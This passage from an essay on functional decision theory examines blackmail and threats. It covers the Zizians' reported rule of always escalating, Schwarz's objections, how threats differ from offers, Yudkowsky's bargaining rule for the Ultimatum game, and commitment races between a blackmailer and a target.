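The Zizians, a small group with roots in the rationalist community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, reportedly drew a rule of never yielding from these theories. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, describes the group as cultlike and linked to six deaths. In November 2026 its alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, was preparing to represent herself against federal gun charges.

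The clearest report of the rule is in Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, August 2025). In a sentence quoted in the newsletter The Ruffian, Brennan blames violence attributed to the group on its members' belief in an obscure version of decision theory under which "you should always escalate when threatened". This is one writer's account of other people's motives, but New Humanist's *Several killings have been linked to a movement that calls itself "rationalist"* supports part of it, reporting that much of Ziz's writing is about "timeless decisions".

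*The Zizians*, a critic's account of the group, describes the argument that giving in to coercion encourages people to coerce you, whereas nobody will try if you always fight bitterly, because it wouldn't be worth it. The critic grants that this is often a good way to think, but objects that the group applied it everywhere, without considering how much stronger the other side might be.

As the table shows, a readiness to fight protects you only if the other side would foresee it and stay away because of it. Suppose police officers have a warrant for Fiona's arrest and would come for her whether they expected her to surrender or resist. Then *d* and *e* are equal, her readiness to surrender doesn't cause the officers to come, and resisting only adds to her losses. If she expected resistance to make them send more officers, she would have even more reason to surrender. Similarly, an electricity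 company that cuts off customers who don't pay does so because supplying them costs money, and it would do the same to a customer who had sworn never to give in.

The reported rule also calls for more than refusal. In mechanical blackmail, Fiona keeps her $1,000 and doesn't attack the blackmailer. FDT would recommend attacking only if the prospect of an attack did more to prevent the threat than the prospect of a refusal, by enough to outweigh what she would lose by attacking. In a comment on bargaining reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky writes that he is "not locked into warfare" with those who demand more than their share, and doesn't look for ways to threaten them back.

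### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

The serious objection to FDT's treatment of blackmail is that FDT refuses too often. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case where paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could end up in this position. You are also certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so a reputation for toughness wouldn't help you. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since you *are* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

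Schwarz's blackmailer has to be more reliable than the story suggests. If ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing a $1 demand only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. FDT recommends paying the blackmailer from the 2017 paper, who is wrong about nine refusers in ten thousand. This makes the case rarer, but Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer who is reliable enough.

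If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in ten million, then ten million people who would refuse lose a total of $1 million on average, because about one of them is ruined. Ten million people who would pay lose a total of $10 million. The refusers lose a tenth as much as a group, but the one who is ruined could have avoided it by paying a dollar. Schwarz and the supporters of FDT can agree on all these figures.

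Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents got into them. CDT wins that test when someone is threatened, since everyone who faces the choice does better by paying. A supporter of FDT will answer that the test leaves out the main advantage of being someone who refuses, which is that you rarely face the choice.

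In 2019 a commenter, artifax, tried to dismiss the problem as impossible, arguing that if the blackmailer never errs, nobody who follows FDT gets blackmailed, so it makes no sense to ask how badly a blackmailed FDT follower would do. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the blackmailer to be infallible. Artifax had also argued that if she can err, the cases where FDT does worse are less likely than those where it does better. This argument is better, but it again appeals to the population average.

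A LessWrong user called dxu replied that if you refuse, you are probably only a hypothetical version of yourself, much like the suggestion that you might be the simulation in Bomb. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Schwarz seems right, but FDT doesn't rely on dxu's claim. Fiona can be certain that she is real and still hold that the forecast depends on the same function as her choice.

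Schwarz also has a more technical objection to how Fiona evaluates refusing. When the predictor is perfect, she imagines a world where no letter comes and she therefore never refuses anything. It is odd to judge an act only by situations in which nobody performs it. In ordinary English, "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true, so a world where she doesn't refuse can't show what would happen if she did. Schwarz recommends that FDT's supporters speak only of what would be the case if FDT's output were "refuse". This would make the theory clearer without changing Fiona's calculation, but it wouldn't make the theory more convincing to someone who wants to know what will happen if she refuses now.

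Schwarz also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by changing what the agent wants. Suppose Carl is so proud that giving in to a blackmailer would feel worse than losing another $999,000. He then refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail while still following CDT, and a good predictor leaves him alone. Similarly, someone who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with the twin. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason, and that a designer who wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours should build a CDT agent who cares about others.

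This is a plausible account of why people often refuse to be bullied, but it doesn't show what an agent without such pride should do. Pride also doesn't adjust to the error rate as Fiona's calculation does, so it doesn't weaken when the rate rises above 0.1%. A proud Carl would refuse even a blackmailer who threatened everybody and would lose $1,000,000 each time, though by his own values he would prefer that to giving in.

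### Threats and offers

"Accept good deals and ignore threats" is useful advice only if you can tell the two apart. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* asks whether blackmail is a basic concept of decision theory or only a name for situations that provoke a certain kind of disapproval. It points out that people judge such cases against a default, roughly what someone would do if they did nothing special. Compared with the default, a threat makes you worse off if you refuse, and an offer makes you better off if you accept.

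By this standard, the driver in the desert makes an offer, because a driver with no hope of payment would have driven past. The blackmailer makes a threat, because with no hope of payment she would have kept quiet to protect herself. But the default isn't always obvious. A second driver might give free rides to stranded people who would never pay, and tell anyone who would pay, "Give me $1,000 when we get there or I'll leave you here." The first driver could use the same words, but being ready to pay the second driver costs Fiona $1,000 and gains her nothing, because she would otherwise have ridden for free.

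To apply FDT, Fiona needs to know only how each driver would treat her if her output were different. She doesn't have to classify the drivers. If the second driver gives refusers a free ride more than 99.9% of the time, refusing costs her less than $1,000 on average, so she refuses. Otherwise she pays. This answers the objection that FDT depends on an undefined notion of blackmail, but the drivers' behavior is hard for Fiona to judge, since both would like her to think that they leave refusers to die.

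Even a genuine offer can be extortionate. If the first driver, with the same 99% accuracy, asked for $900,000, being someone who pays would cost Fiona $901,000 on average. That is still less than $990,000, so she would pay. She would agree to any price up to about $989,900. If the driver set the price by predicting how much she would accept, Fiona would do better with a policy of turning down high prices. But she would then have to choose her policy with the driver's response in mind, so the problem becomes one of bargaining.

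In a comment on bargaining quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for such cases. He uses the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose Yudkowsky is the proposer and thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player threatens to reject anything less than $6. Yudkowsky would offer the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and so would gain nothing by demanding more than $5.

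Yudkowsky gets about $3.33 on average with this rule, less than the $4 he would get by always giving in. He still gives in most of the time. The rule also depends on an idea of what is fair. If two players both use it and each thinks $6 is their fair share, they will sometimes both get nothing.

### A blackmailer who commits first

Mechanical blackmail is easy for Fiona because the blackmailer predicts Fiona's response before deciding whether to start the program. Suppose the blackmailer instead resolves to start it whatever she expects Fiona to do. Fiona then pays (the last row of the table), so a blackmailer who can foresee this has a reason to make that resolution.

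Fiona could also commit herself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a target may announce publicly that she will never give in, so that giving in would cost her credibility and her refusal becomes easier to believe. The gains and losses are as follows, with Fiona's first:

| | Blackmailer starts the program only if she expects payment | Blackmailer starts the program regardless |
|---|---|---|
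| Fiona would pay | −$1,000, +$1,000 | −$1,000, +$1,000 |
| Fiona would refuse | $0, $0 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If Fiona is certain to refuse, the blackmailer does best by starting the program only when she expects payment, but if the blackmailer is certain to start it regardless, Fiona does best by paying. Each therefore wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, both lose $1,000,000. Fiona's formula doesn't settle which of them should adapt, because it needs a graph of what depends on what, and here each side's policy seems to depend on the other's. Yudkowsky listed this problem of "who acts first" as open in 2009.

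A supporter of FDT can reply that Fiona should ask why the blackmailer made the resolution. If she made it because she expected people like Fiona to pay, then the resolution itself depends on Fiona's output, and Fiona should refuse, as she refuses an ordinary threat. She should give way only to dangers that would have arisen anyway, such as rockfalls, or threats from blackmailers who would make them even if nobody ever paid. On this view, a blackmailer gains nothing by making the resolution, provided she can foresee that Fiona will still refuse.

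This is a good reply to a blackmailer who considers how Fiona will respond before deciding whether to threaten her. But the blackmailer can use the same reasoning and resolve to ignore any refusal that a target adopted to deter blackmailers. The reply gives no reason why Fiona's resolution should come before the blackmailer's. One asymmetry does favour the target. If everyone refuses, threats disappear and nobody loses anything, whereas if every blackmailer holds firm against people who refuse, the blackmailers suffer too. Both sides therefore have a reason to prefer a world without threats to a fight, but this doesn't guarantee that threats will disappear.

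Yudkowsky's rule for the Ultimatum game would reduce the damage. Suppose Fiona pays with a probability of 99.9%, and the blackmailer can foresee this probability but not whether Fiona will actually pay. If the blackmailer starts the program, on average she gains 0.999 × $1,000 = $999 and loses 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, so she is $1 worse off than if she had left Fiona alone. If she has committed to the blackmail and starts the program anyway, Fiona loses $1,999 on average instead of $1,000,000. Fiona can therefore make the threat unprofitable without always refusing. However, this works only against blackmailers who care about their own losses, and if the blackmailer expected to lose less from publication, Fiona would have to pay with a lower probability, which would put her at greater risk.

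Yudkowsky expects that some correct version of this reasoning covers all such cases, and thinks that races to commit first happen only between agents who would respond foolishly to someone else's commitment. LessWrong's account of the basilisk is more cautious, noting that nobody has formally shown that agents using theories like TDT give in to blackmail, or managed to define an equilibrium without blackmail.
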